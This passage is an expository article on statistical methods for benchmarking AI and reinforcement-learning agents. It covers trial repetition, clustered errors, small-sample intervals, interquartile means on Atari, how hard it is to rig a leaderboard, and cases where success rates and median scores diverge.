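The case for more tasks assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the benchmark and can get new tasks at no extra cost. If only the existing tasks matter, the between-task term disappears and every trial counts equally, as in the power calculation for SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), each agent attempts each task five times. With the variances above, the four extra trials per task reduce the standard error from 3.0 points to 1.3 for those 89 tasks, but only from 5.1 to 4.3 for the wider population of tasks.

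New tasks are also expensive, because someone has to write and check them. Let a task cost c_p and a trial c_g. A budget B then buys B/(c_p + T·c_g) tasks, and the variance of the mean becomes

(σ_b² + σ_w²/T) × (c_p + T·c_g) / B

When this is multiplied out, two terms depend on T. One (σ_b²·c_g·T) grows with it and the other (σ_w²·c_p/T) shrinks. The total is smallest where they are equal, which gives the optimum that Zhou and colleagues use:

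T* = √(σ_w²·c_p / (σ_b²·c_g))

If a task costs $200 and a trial costs $2, the optimum for the example variances is about seven trials per task. If 20 agents will share the benchmark, each agent's share of a task's cost is $10 and the optimum falls to one or two. Exceeding the optimum makes fairly little difference, so a rough guess at the costs is enough.

Comparing two agents makes repetition more valuable. When both attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task and analyse the differences. A task that is hard for both then adds little noise. Miller gives the variance of the mean difference, which for T trials per agent at each task is

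(ω² + σ_A²/T + σ_B²/T) / N

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two agents' within-task variances, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the agents. ω² equals the sum of their between-task variances minus twice the covariance, so it is small when the same tasks are hard for both agents.

If two versions of one agent each have the variances above, and their true success rates on the tasks have a correlation of 0.9, then ω² is 0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.03. On 100 tasks, going from one trial to four reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores from 4.4 points to 2.6, while the standard error of a single agent's score falls only from 4.8 to 4.1. Using the same number of trials to run 400 tasks once each would reduce the standard error of the difference further, to 2.2 points, but this advantage is small enough that the choice can depend on the cost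 of writing new tasks.

Even with pairing, a small benchmark can't reliably detect small differences. In Miller's example with 198 questions and noisier answers, running ten trials instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Detecting a 3-point difference requires about 969 questions even with no trial noise, and GAIA's validation set has 165.

Some quantities also require repeated trials, however precise the estimates need to be. With one trial per task, evaluators can't separate σ_b² from σ_w², calculate the ICC or tell how often an agent succeeds on every attempt. Zhou and colleagues consider this the main reason to run their benchmark more than once.

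### Clustered errors

On the invented grid of four tasks and five trials, treating every trial as independent gave too small a standard error for new tasks. Survey statisticians call the factor by which this understates the variance the design effect:

1 + (T − 1)ρ

With 64 trials per task and an ICC of 0.5, treating the trials as independent understates the variance by a factor of 32.5 and makes the standard error 5.7 times too small. Mustahsan and colleagues give the formula for independent trials in their methods section, which would produce an interval of about ±1.5 points for GPT-5 on FRAMES. But they report an interval of ±8.5 points, which matches a calculation from the 50 task means.

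Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. To calculate one, you subtract the overall mean from every score, add up the deviations within each cluster, and square each cluster's total. You then add the squares, take the square root, and divide by the number of scores. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, their deviations add up to a large total, which increases the standard error. If the scores are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the usual formula.

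For repeated trials, each task is a cluster. On the invented grid, the deviations from the overall mean add up to 185, 25, −165 and −45 for the four tasks, and the clustered standard error is 12.7. This is lower than the 14.6 calculated from the four task means because the clustered formula has no correction for a small number of clusters.

Tasks can also form clusters. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used the published results of 129 agents to simulate 40-task evaluations. Scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when the tasks were a random sample of the 500, and 9.0 points when they came from two repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

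Qiu also tested the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole repositories from the results and measures how much the score changes. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories but only 53% of the time with two, because two repositories give little information about how much repositories differ. Taking that information from ten earlier agents' results raised coverage to 94% or 95%.

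### Intervals for small benchmarks

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent scores is nearly normally distributed. With few tasks, this approximation can be very poor. If an agent fails all 26 questions on GAIA level 3, with one trial each, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/26) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if failure were certain. If the agent solves two, the interval runs from −3% to 18%.

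The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate success rate instead of the observed one. It contains every candidate rate that is within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed rate. For 26 tasks, the interval is 0% to 13% with no successes and 2% to 24% with two. Another option is a simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After S successes in N tasks, the rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For no successes in 26 tasks, it is 0.1% to 12.8%.

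*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* compares the methods on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated level, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster came close at every size.

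This test favours the Bayesian methods because the simulations draw the true success rates from the same distributions that the methods assume. Under that condition, a Bayesian interval is guaranteed to have the right coverage on average. The results with other distributions are more persuasive, because the Bayesian interval's coverage generally stayed at least as good as the normal interval's.

### Hierarchical and beta-binomial models

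A hierarchical model estimates the success rates of all tasks together and pulls each one towards the average, most strongly for tasks with few trials. With the example variances and an average success rate of 64%, a beta model estimates a success rate of about 96% for a task that succeeded in all four trials and about 8% for one that failed all four. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses such estimates to save money by no longer repeating a task once its outcomes are consistent, and by ending the evaluation once the overall interval is narrow enough.

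Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, start from the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It predicts the chance of success from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. They compare a binomial version, in which repeated trials are coin tosses with exactly the predicted chance p, with a beta-binomial version, in which each agent-task pair has its own chance that varies around p. A concentration parameter κ controls how closely it stays to p. For T trials, the variance of the number of successes becomes

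T·p(1 − p) × [1 + (T − 1)/(κ + 1)]

The factor in brackets is the design effect again, with 1/(κ + 1) as the intraclass correlation.

The beta-binomial version fitted much better on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Results varied more than binomial sampling predicts, and standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether cheaper models can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, also found that beta-binomial models predicted repeated results much better.

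This extra variability is measured around the Rasch prediction, so it need not mean that agents are more erratic from one trial to the next. If an agent is especially good at one kind of task, its results there will differ from what its general ability predicts, even if every trial of a task is independent and has a fixed chance of success. Trials that share a slow server or a changed web page would produce the same pattern. The two explanations cannot be separated using only the number of successes for each agent and task.

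An evaluator who wants an interval for a single agent's mean score could bootstrap by task, keeping each task's trials together. With 100 tasks, this interval is typically about 2% narrower than one based on the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. With 10 tasks, it is about 18% narrower. So for a complete grid with a hundred or more tasks, a hierarchical model adds little to the interval for the mean. For smaller grids, using the t interval corrects much of the bootstrap interval's shortfall in width.

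The models add more when results are missing from the grid, when individual tasks are of interest, or when clusters are unlabeled. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group similar prompts by a numerical representation of their content. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, their model's average error was 4% to 73% lower.

### What repetition costs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine agent benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per trial. Five times as many trials would have cost about $200,000. The cost per trial varied widely because Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800, so running each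 benchmark ten times would cost around $8,000 per agent.

The tables in the preprint *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) give the accuracy of an agent's best run when it had several, which favours agents with more runs. On a 50-task benchmark with a within-task variance of 0.08, the run-to-run standard deviation is 4 percentage points, and the better of two runs is on average 2.3 points above the agent's true mean.

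Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed 29,923 of the leaderboard's trials and found that repeats of the same model, scaffold and task were rare. They estimated how reliably each benchmark would rank agents on new tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was at least 0.93 for fixed pairings of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models regardless of scaffold.

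Most of the benchmarks used only two scaffolds, and some models do better in one than in the other. Running more tasks or trials cannot average out that difference. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. An evaluator who wants to rank models and has already run a few hundred tasks may therefore learn more from adding a third scaffold than from adding tasks or trials.

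## Mean, median and interquartile mean: game-playing agents on Atari

One task on a pass-or-fail benchmark can change the mean by at most one divided by the number of tasks, but when scores have no upper limit, one very high score can outweigh all the others. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, have long faced this problem with old Atari video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) tested the usual summaries by running published methods many more times than earlier papers had.

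Their main case was Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which an agent gets 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, to learn each game. The agents are neural networks trained from scratch, not language models. Each run therefore includes training a new agent on each game from a new random starting point, called a seed, and then scoring it.

### Human-normalised scores

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a common scale:

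(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

Scores are normalized so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. In Boxing, the usual raw reference scores are 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for a human, and the maximum is 100. A perfect agent therefore gets a normalized score of 8.3, which adds more to the mean than human-level play in eight other games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as easy games that inflate the mean this way.

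For this reason, papers on Atari 100k usually reported the median. They averaged the runs of each game and took the median of the 26 averages, which depends only on the 13th and 14th in rank order. An agent's scores on its twelve weakest games could drop to zero without changing the median.

The median is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose an agent always scores 0 on one game and 0.4 on another, and scores 0 or 1.2 with equal probability on a third. The true averages are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, so the true median is 0.4. But with one run per game, the observed median is 0 half the time and 0.4 the other half, or 0.2 on average. With two runs per game it averages 0.3, and with three 0.35. For other combinations of games, the observed median is too high on average. The mean is unbiased because chance errors in the game averages cancel out in expectation.

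### One hundred runs of each method

Most papers on Atari 100k had used three or five runs, and a few had used ten or twenty. Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five published methods 100 times on each of the 26 games, which gave 2,600 scores per method. They repeatedly drew small sets of runs from these scores to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

The medians varied widely from one small set of runs to another, and they were also biased. For a method called SPR, the typical median from five runs differed from the median of all 100 by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a rival method, DrQ(ε). The size and direction of the bias depended on the method, so it would not cancel out in a comparison.

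In another test, Agarwal and colleagues compared two sets of SPR runs after raising all the scores in one set by a fixed percentage. Using the median, they needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. They estimated that this benchmark requires 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 many researchers had assumed were enough, and more than most research groups could afford. On the full-length version of the Atari benchmark, even five runs of 50 games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time.

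Some published rankings did not hold up. Earlier papers had given OTR a higher median than DER, but the 100 runs suggested that DER may be the better of the two. CURL had also appeared to beat DER, but its score came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, it far exceeded CURL's published result. More runs would not have corrected this second ranking, because the error came from the scoring procedure rather than chance.

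### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM). To calculate it, you pool the scores from all games and runs, sort them, remove the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. Take one run on each of eight games, with these invented scores:

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 8.4

The mean is 12/8 = 1.5, the median is (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4, and the interquartile mean is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 1.0)/4 = 0.5. The mean suggests an agent well above human level, although it beats the human on only two games. The three summaries also respond differently when some of the scores change:

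| Change to the scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Best game doubles to 16.8 | 2.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Three weakest games all score 0 | 1.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Third-best game rises from 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Two weakest games rise to 0.2 | 1.54 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The interquartile mean averages the middle half of all the scores, whereas the median depends on one or two games. In the Atari experiment, the interquartile mean had less bias than the median and narrower confidence intervals, and it needed far fewer runs to detect a given improvement.

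A quarter of 18 scores is 4.5, and the definition doesn't specify how to treat the scores at the boundary. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports two versions of the interquartile mean, which differ for 18 scores but agree for 12.

### The stratified bootstrap

The scores are often so skewed that the usual confidence interval based on the standard error is misleading. Agarwal and colleagues instead use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples each game's runs separately. For each game, a program draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the interquartile mean of the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means is the confidence interval.

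Because the games stay fixed, the interval applies only to these 26 games. It also tends to be too narrow when there are few runs. For the mean, with N runs per game, the interval is √((N − 1)/N) times as wide as it should be, which makes it about 18% too narrow with three runs and 11% with five.

### Performance profiles and the probability of improvement

A performance profile gives the share of all scores above τ for every threshold τ, rather than reducing the scores to a single number. In the example, five of the eight scores are above 0.25 and two are above 1, so the curve passes through 62.5% and 25% at those points. If a score above τ counts as a success, the curve shows the success rate at each threshold. An agent whose curve is above another's everywhere is ahead at every threshold, but if the curves cross, the order depends on the threshold.

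The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of method X beats a run of method Y on a randomly chosen game:

P(X > Y) = (1/M) Σ P(Xₘ > Yₘ)

where M is the number of games. To estimate it for one game, you compare every run of X with every run of Y and count a tie as half a win. Suppose X scores 3, 5 and 10 on a game and Y scores 4, 6 and 7. X has the higher mean (6 against 5.7) but wins only four of the nine comparisons.

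Agarwal and colleagues calculated this probability for methods tested on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Several published improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. One method, UCB-DrAC, had a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR, the method it was supposed to improve on. These figures measure how often a method wins, not how confident researchers can be that it is better on average. With enough runs, researchers could be certain that a method is better on average and still find that it wins only 60% of comparisons. The measure also does not reflect the size of a win, so improvements of 1% and 100% on every game can produce the same probability.

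The interquartile mean and the number of games won can give different impressions of how two agents compare. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, a new method called MeanQ-BBF has an interquartile mean of 0.96 on Atari 100k, compared with 0.84 for BBF and 0.72 for a scaled-up BBF. It beats the scaled-up version on 19 of the 26 games but BBF on only 15. MeanQ-BBF's interquartile mean is 14% higher than BBF's, but winning 15 games is weak evidence that it is better, because a fair coin tossed 26 times would come up heads at least 15 times about 28% of the time.

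### What trimming removes

The last row of the table above shows a weakness of the interquartile mean. An agent that makes its first progress on the two hardest games gets no credit for it, and those may be the games that researchers care about most.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1. For the eight scores it is 0.49, and it falls to 0.45 when the two weakest games improve. It ignores any amount by which a score exceeds the target, so Boxing cannot dominate it. They also consider the average of the lowest quarter of the scores, which the interquartile mean leaves out.

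*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that trimming can hide failed runs. On PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, about 5% of the runs of DQN, a well-known learning method, ended with very low scores. On Cliff World, a small share of DQN agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately every time. If researchers trim the runs within one environment, failures this rare fall in the discarded bottom quarter, no matter how many runs there are. Researchers who use the plain mean may still miss the failures, since ten runs on PuddleWorld have a 60% chance of containing none.

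The same work notes in defense of the interquartile mean that its inventors intended it for collections of environments, not for multiple runs in a single environment. Atari games range from nearly trivial (Pong) to nearly impossible without prior knowledge (Montezuma's Revenge), and games at either extreme don't help much in comparing methods.

This reply is only partly convincing, because trimming can remove failed runs from a collection too. *SUN* (2026) compares methods for exploring mazes and other environments. One variant ranked second by the interquartile mean but fifth by the median, because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. The median used each maze's average, which included the collapsed runs, while the interquartile mean trimmed them. *SUN* presents this as an advantage of the interquartile mean, since it describes typical performance. The collapses probably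 matter more to someone who will train the agent once and then rely on it.

### What normalising decides

Converting scores to a common scale already determines much of the result. If the human reference player was poor at a game, agents will get high normalised scores on it, and the interquartile mean will tend to discard those scores as part of the top quarter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* also questions whether the human reference is fair. People need time to see the screen and move their fingers, so an agent that beats them by a huge margin may simply have fewer constraints.

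Other reference points have similar problems. Papers on Procgen often divided each score by that of PPO, a standard method. Agarwal and colleagues found that this produced a few extreme values that dominated the mean, and recommend using each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from recorded behaviour and set a score of 1 at the performance of the player that produced the recordings. The same performance in the same environment can therefore earn a higher score if the recordings came from a weaker player.

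The probability of improvement largely avoids this problem. It compares runs only within a game, so changing a game's scale has no effect.

None of these summaries can correct for tuning some methods more carefully than others. When Omi and colleagues used settings based on the original papers, the method BCQ was ahead of IQL on 49 datasets. After they tuned both methods thoroughly, IQL was ahead by both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. They also found that different subsets of their datasets, each about as large as an established benchmark, could produce conflicting rankings.

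### Rigging a leaderboard

The extreme scores discussed so far came from easy games or bad luck, but a developer can also create them deliberately by training a model on the benchmark's tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, analyse this with social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. They treat tasks as voters, models as candidates and training on a task as bribing a voter, then calculate how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model at the top.

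The best way to raise a mean score is to work on the tasks with the most room for improvement. Suppose a model's mean score trails the leader's by 10 percentage points on a benchmark of 57 tasks. To catch up, it needs a total gain of 57 × 0.10 = 5.7. If it can gain 0.5 on each of the best targets, twelve tasks are enough.

When agents are ranked by median score, the developer only needs twelve of the 24 task scores to reach the best rival's median, because Gordienko and colleagues use the upper of the two middle scores as the median. The other twelve scores don't have to improve.

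The researchers applied the calculation to two collections of test questions for language models. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, with results for 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507. They also tested two rules based on comparisons between models. Mean win rate averages the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task. Pairwise majority requires the winner to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model:

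| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BBH (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The median is clearly harder to rig than the mean on MMLU, but slightly easier on BBH. But when Gordienko and colleagues adjusted for how much useful improvement was available to each model, the mean was harder to rig than the median on both benchmarks (0.57 against 0.45 on MMLU and 0.81 against 0.50 on BBH). So although the median resists outliers, it does not reliably protect against a developer who chooses which scores to raise.

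Gordienko and colleagues did not test the interquartile mean, but trimming would not prevent this kind of manipulation. In the example with eight games, raising the worst score above the best one puts it in the discarded top quarter and moves every other score down a rank. The middle four scores become 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the interquartile mean rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

Mean win rate was the hardest to rig on both benchmarks, but a model's score depends on which other models are on the leaderboard, so adding or removing one model can change the order of two others. HELM, a Stanford project that evaluates language models, originally used mean win rate. In 2025 its new leaderboard used the mean score instead, partly because of this dependence on other models and partly because small changes in scores could have a large effect on win rates.

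The counts in the table assume that training on a task always produces a perfect score and never lowers scores on other tasks. Real leaks of test questions may raise scores less, so a developer would often need to train on more tasks than the table lists.

### Benchmarks of language-model agents

The interquartile mean is still a standard recommendation in reinforcement learning, including in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but it seems to be rare in benchmarks of language-model agents. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), which tests 17 models on the cooperative card game Hanabi, reports interquartile means with 95% intervals in an appendix. They support the conclusions of the main results, although the gain from training a small model on records of play shrinks from 1 point to 0.6.

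Some papers use the term "performance profile" for a different curve. In *MLE-Dojo* (2025), which tests agents on machine-learning engineering, the curve gives the share of tasks on which an agent comes within a given factor of the best agent's result. The area under the curve is an overall score. *LLM-First Search* (2025) uses the same method to compare search strategies for language models. Results are measured against the best competitor on each task, so adding a stronger competitor can lower the curves of all the others. Mean win rate has the same drawback.

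Other recent benchmarks use plain or weighted means. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), on organising scattered information, averages three families of tasks with equal weight. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has agents learn 20 unfamiliar games and gives each of the five hardest three times the weight of an ordinary game. Its scores are percentages of a reference score, which for some games is a proven optimum. When scores cannot go far above 100, no single game can dominate the mean, so there is less reason to trim extreme scores. The extra weight increases the influence of the hardest games, which an interquartile mean might remove.

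The case for a robust summary is stronger for *1GC-7RC* (2026), which gives agents seven research problems to solve on one graphics card. Its overall score is the average improvement relative to a baseline, which has no upper limit for measures where higher is better. Raising accuracy from 10% to 60% counts as an improvement of 5.0, but the same result recorded as a fall in the error rate from 90% to 40% would count as only 0.56.

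## More successes, lower typical score: agents given a larger budget or extra help

An intervention can make an agent succeed more often but lower its typical score. In this invented example, a developer runs an agent on one task ten times without an intervention and ten times with it. Scores range from 0 to 100, and the success threshold is 80.

- Without the intervention: 60, 62, 64, 65, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 85
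- With it: 40, 45, 50, 55, 58, 62, 90, 95, 98, 100

| Statistic | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Mean | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Median | 67 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 7.2 | 23.7 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 40 |

Depending on the statistic, the developer could report that the intervention quadruples the success rate, does almost nothing, or makes the typical result worse.

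Ten trials per arm are too few to establish either the rise in successes or the fall in the median. By Fisher's exact test, the five successes would split at least this unevenly between the arms about 30% of the time by chance alone. For the typical score, a trial with the intervention beats a trial without it in 41.5 of the 100 possible comparisons (a tie counts as half), and a rank test based on this count gives a p-value of about 0.5. The clearest difference between the arms is the spread, which more than triples.

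To detect a true difference between success rates of 10% and 40% with 80% power, each arm needs about 30 trials. The calculation is the one for comparing two coding agents, with the variance of a pass-or-fail trial in place of σ²:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.24) / 0.09 ≈ 29

Fisher's test is cautious with small samples, so a developer who plans to use it should run closer to 40.

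### How the success rate and the median come apart

The median score is at or above the success threshold if more than half of the trials succeed, and below it if fewer than half do. An intervention that raises the success rate from 40% to 60% therefore also raises the median. The success rate and the median can move in opposite directions only when the success rate stays on the same side of 50%. They can't on a single pass-or-fail task, where the median is either a pass or a fail.

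One way to get a conflict is to make the agent bolder. Suppose the task is to speed up a program. An agent that makes small edits gets a modest gain nearly every time, while an agent that rewrites the program from scratch may produce something much faster or something that doesn't run. For bell-shaped scores with median m and standard deviation s, the success rate depends on how many standard deviations the threshold t lies above the median:

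(t − m) / s

In the example, this distance falls from (80 − 67)/7.2 = 1.8 to (80 − 60)/23.7 = 0.84. About 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and 20% lies more than 0.84 above it, so the wider spread outweighs the lower median. The scores with the intervention are not bell-shaped, so the 20% indicates only the direction of the change, not its size. If the typical score were above the threshold, the same widening would reduce the number of successes.

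Leaving out unfinished trials can produce the same pattern even when no trial gets worse. Suppose that with a short time limit, six of ten trials finish, with scores of 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85, and four run out of time. With a longer limit, the six score the same as before and the other four finish with 30, 40, 50 and 82. Successes rise from two to three, but the median of the finished trials falls from 72.5 to 67.5 and their mean from 72.5 to 63.7. If unfinished trials count as 0, the median rises from 62.5 to 67.5 and the mean from 43.5 to 63.7. So whether extra time appears to raise the typical score depends on how the evaluator scores unfinished trials.

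### More time on scientific tasks

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* when they gave coding agents more time. Their tasks require an agent to find a published specialist model, prepare the data and write the code to run it. The specialist is better than the agent's own language model on three of the four main tasks: estimating the redshifts of galaxies from images (redshift shows how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light), identifying promoter regions in DNA, and predicting how RNA molecules fold. On the fourth, a set of astronomy exam questions, the specialist is worse and the agent should ignore it.

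The researchers varied the information in the prompt, the use of reasoning, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes) and the size of the language model. They tested all 432 combinations five times on each of the four tasks, which gave 8,640 trials. An agent that failed to submit an answer in time got no score. On average across the tasks, 42% of the combinations finished in some of their trials but not in others.

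For the three tasks with a useful specialist, the main score is the share of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist that the agent closes:

G = (S − B) / (R − B)

where S is the agent's score, B is the score of the language model without tools, and R is the specialist's. An agent that matches the specialist gets 1.

With more time, the smallest model finished more trials but scored lower on those it finished. The table gives the change in G from the 5-minute limit to the 20-minute limit, with 95% bootstrap intervals. "Matched" trials come only from combinations of settings where at least one trial finished under each time limit.

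| Model (Qwen3.5) | Mean, all finished trials | Median, all finished trials | Mean, matched | Median, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (35B) | −0.067 (−0.093 to −0.039) | −0.137 (−0.185 to −0.073) | −0.045 (−0.074 to −0.017) | −0.107 (−0.157 to −0.027) |
| Medium (122B) | −0.030 (−0.053 to −0.010) | −0.018 (−0.033 to 0.000) | −0.021 (−0.042 to 0.001) | −0.004 (−0.029 to 0.005) |
| Large (397B) | +0.025 (0.000 to 0.047) | +0.015 (−0.002 to 0.027) | +0.036 (0.014 to 0.059) | +0.016 (0.004 to 0.028) |

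Matching reduces the small model's losses but does not remove them. When the researchers kept only combinations with at least three finished trials under every limit, the loss disappeared, and the mean was 0.81 at 5 minutes and 0.82 at 20. They conclude that part of the loss is a selection effect, because the longer limit lets weak trials finish.

The size of that part is hard to determine. Selection can still affect the looser matching, since a combination that finished once with five minutes and five times with twenty minutes contributes four extra trials, which may be the weak ones. The strict matching mostly removes this problem, but it also leaves out the combinations that struggle to finish, where extra time may do real harm. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent that doesn't know what to do spends the time going further down a wrong path. The redshift task fits this explanation,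 since more time lowered the mean score of agents without extra information, even among matched combinations.

The large model gained from extra time. The same difference between small and large models appeared on an added task, diagnosing heart conditions from electrocardiograms. A developer who tested only one model size could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about other sizes.

The number of finished trials rises for the small model in this experiment. A trial can finish with a useless answer, so this is not yet a case of more successes with a lower median.

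### Extra help on the redshift task

The same study contains such a case in its comparison of prompts with and without extra information. The score on the redshift task is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every galaxy the average redshift, and negative for anything worse. Wiedmann and colleagues count a trial as a genuine attempt if R² exceeds 0.25, and this cutoff can also serve as a success threshold. The table covers only finished trials and compares agents that received no extra information with agents that were told which specialist model to use and how to load it.

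| Time limit | Extra information | Trials above 0.25 | Mean R² | Median R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | None | 10.9% | −0.429 | −0.34 |
| 5 minutes | Loading instructions | 23.9% | −0.605 | −0.55 |
| 20 minutes | None | 7.8% | −0.713 | −0.50 |
| 20 minutes | Loading instructions | 34.1% | −0.380 | −0.34 |

With a five-minute limit, the instructions more than doubled the success rate but lowered both the mean and the median. With ten minutes, they raised the success rate from 8.0% to 28.1% but lowered the mean from −0.441 to −0.560. With twenty minutes, they improved the success rate, the mean and the median.

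A likely reason is that the instructions explained how to load the specialist but not how to prepare the images. According to the full recipe that other agents received, skipping this preparation makes the specialist's output nearly useless. An agent could do well if it worked out the preparation itself, but otherwise it could end up less accurate than agents using a cruder method. Every finished trial with the full recipe matched the specialist's R² of 0.753.

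Selection may also contribute to the fall in the median here. Agents with less information took longer, so the instructions probably let more trials finish within the 5-minute limit, including weak ones. If so, the number of successes rose by more than the percentages suggest, but some of the fall in the median came from trials that would otherwise have had no score. The researchers present these figures to show the effect of time and do not test the difference between the two prompts. Each row covers at most 180 trials.

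This is one documented case of the success rate and the median moving in opposite directions, on one task under one time limit. We can't infer much from it about how common the pattern is. Readers can't detect the pattern in studies that report only means and success rates, which are the main statistics in two recent papers on office and workflow agents, *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

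The gap-closed score would have hidden the problem on this task. The language model alone gets an R² of −2.701, so an agent that predicts the average redshift for every galaxy, which gives an R² of 0, closes (0 + 2.701)/(0.753 + 2.701), or 78%, of the gap. The mean gap-closed score over all finished redshift trials is 75%, although more than half of them have an R² below 0.25.

### Comparing the same kind of trial

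When an intervention changes which trials produce a score, the simplest way to reduce the resulting bias is to give unfinished trials the lowest possible score. This is reasonable if the user gets nothing from an unfinished trial. As long as more than half of the trials finish, the median doesn't depend on exactly how low that score is.

If no such score makes sense, a worst-case calculation can show how much of the drop in accuracy selection could explain. On the astronomy exam, agents without extra information finished 92.8% of trials with an accuracy of 0.699, while agents with the full recipe for running the weaker specialist finished 95.7% with an accuracy of 0.617. Suppose the recipe's only effect was to let an extra 2.9% of trials finish, and that these got every question wrong. Accuracy would then be 0.699 × 92.8/95.7, or 0.678. The observed accuracy is about 6 points lower, so selection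 of this kind can't explain the whole drop. The recipe must have made some agents' answers worse, probably by leading them to rely more on a specialist they should have ignored.

A third option is to compare only trials that succeed in both arms. *DetourBench* (2026) does this to measure how directly agents reach a solution. Each task is a network of records, and a program searches it exhaustively for the fewest accesses that solve the task. Efficiency is defined only for successful trials and equals this minimum divided by the number of accesses the agent made, so an agent that uses 16 accesses where 12 would do gets 0.75.

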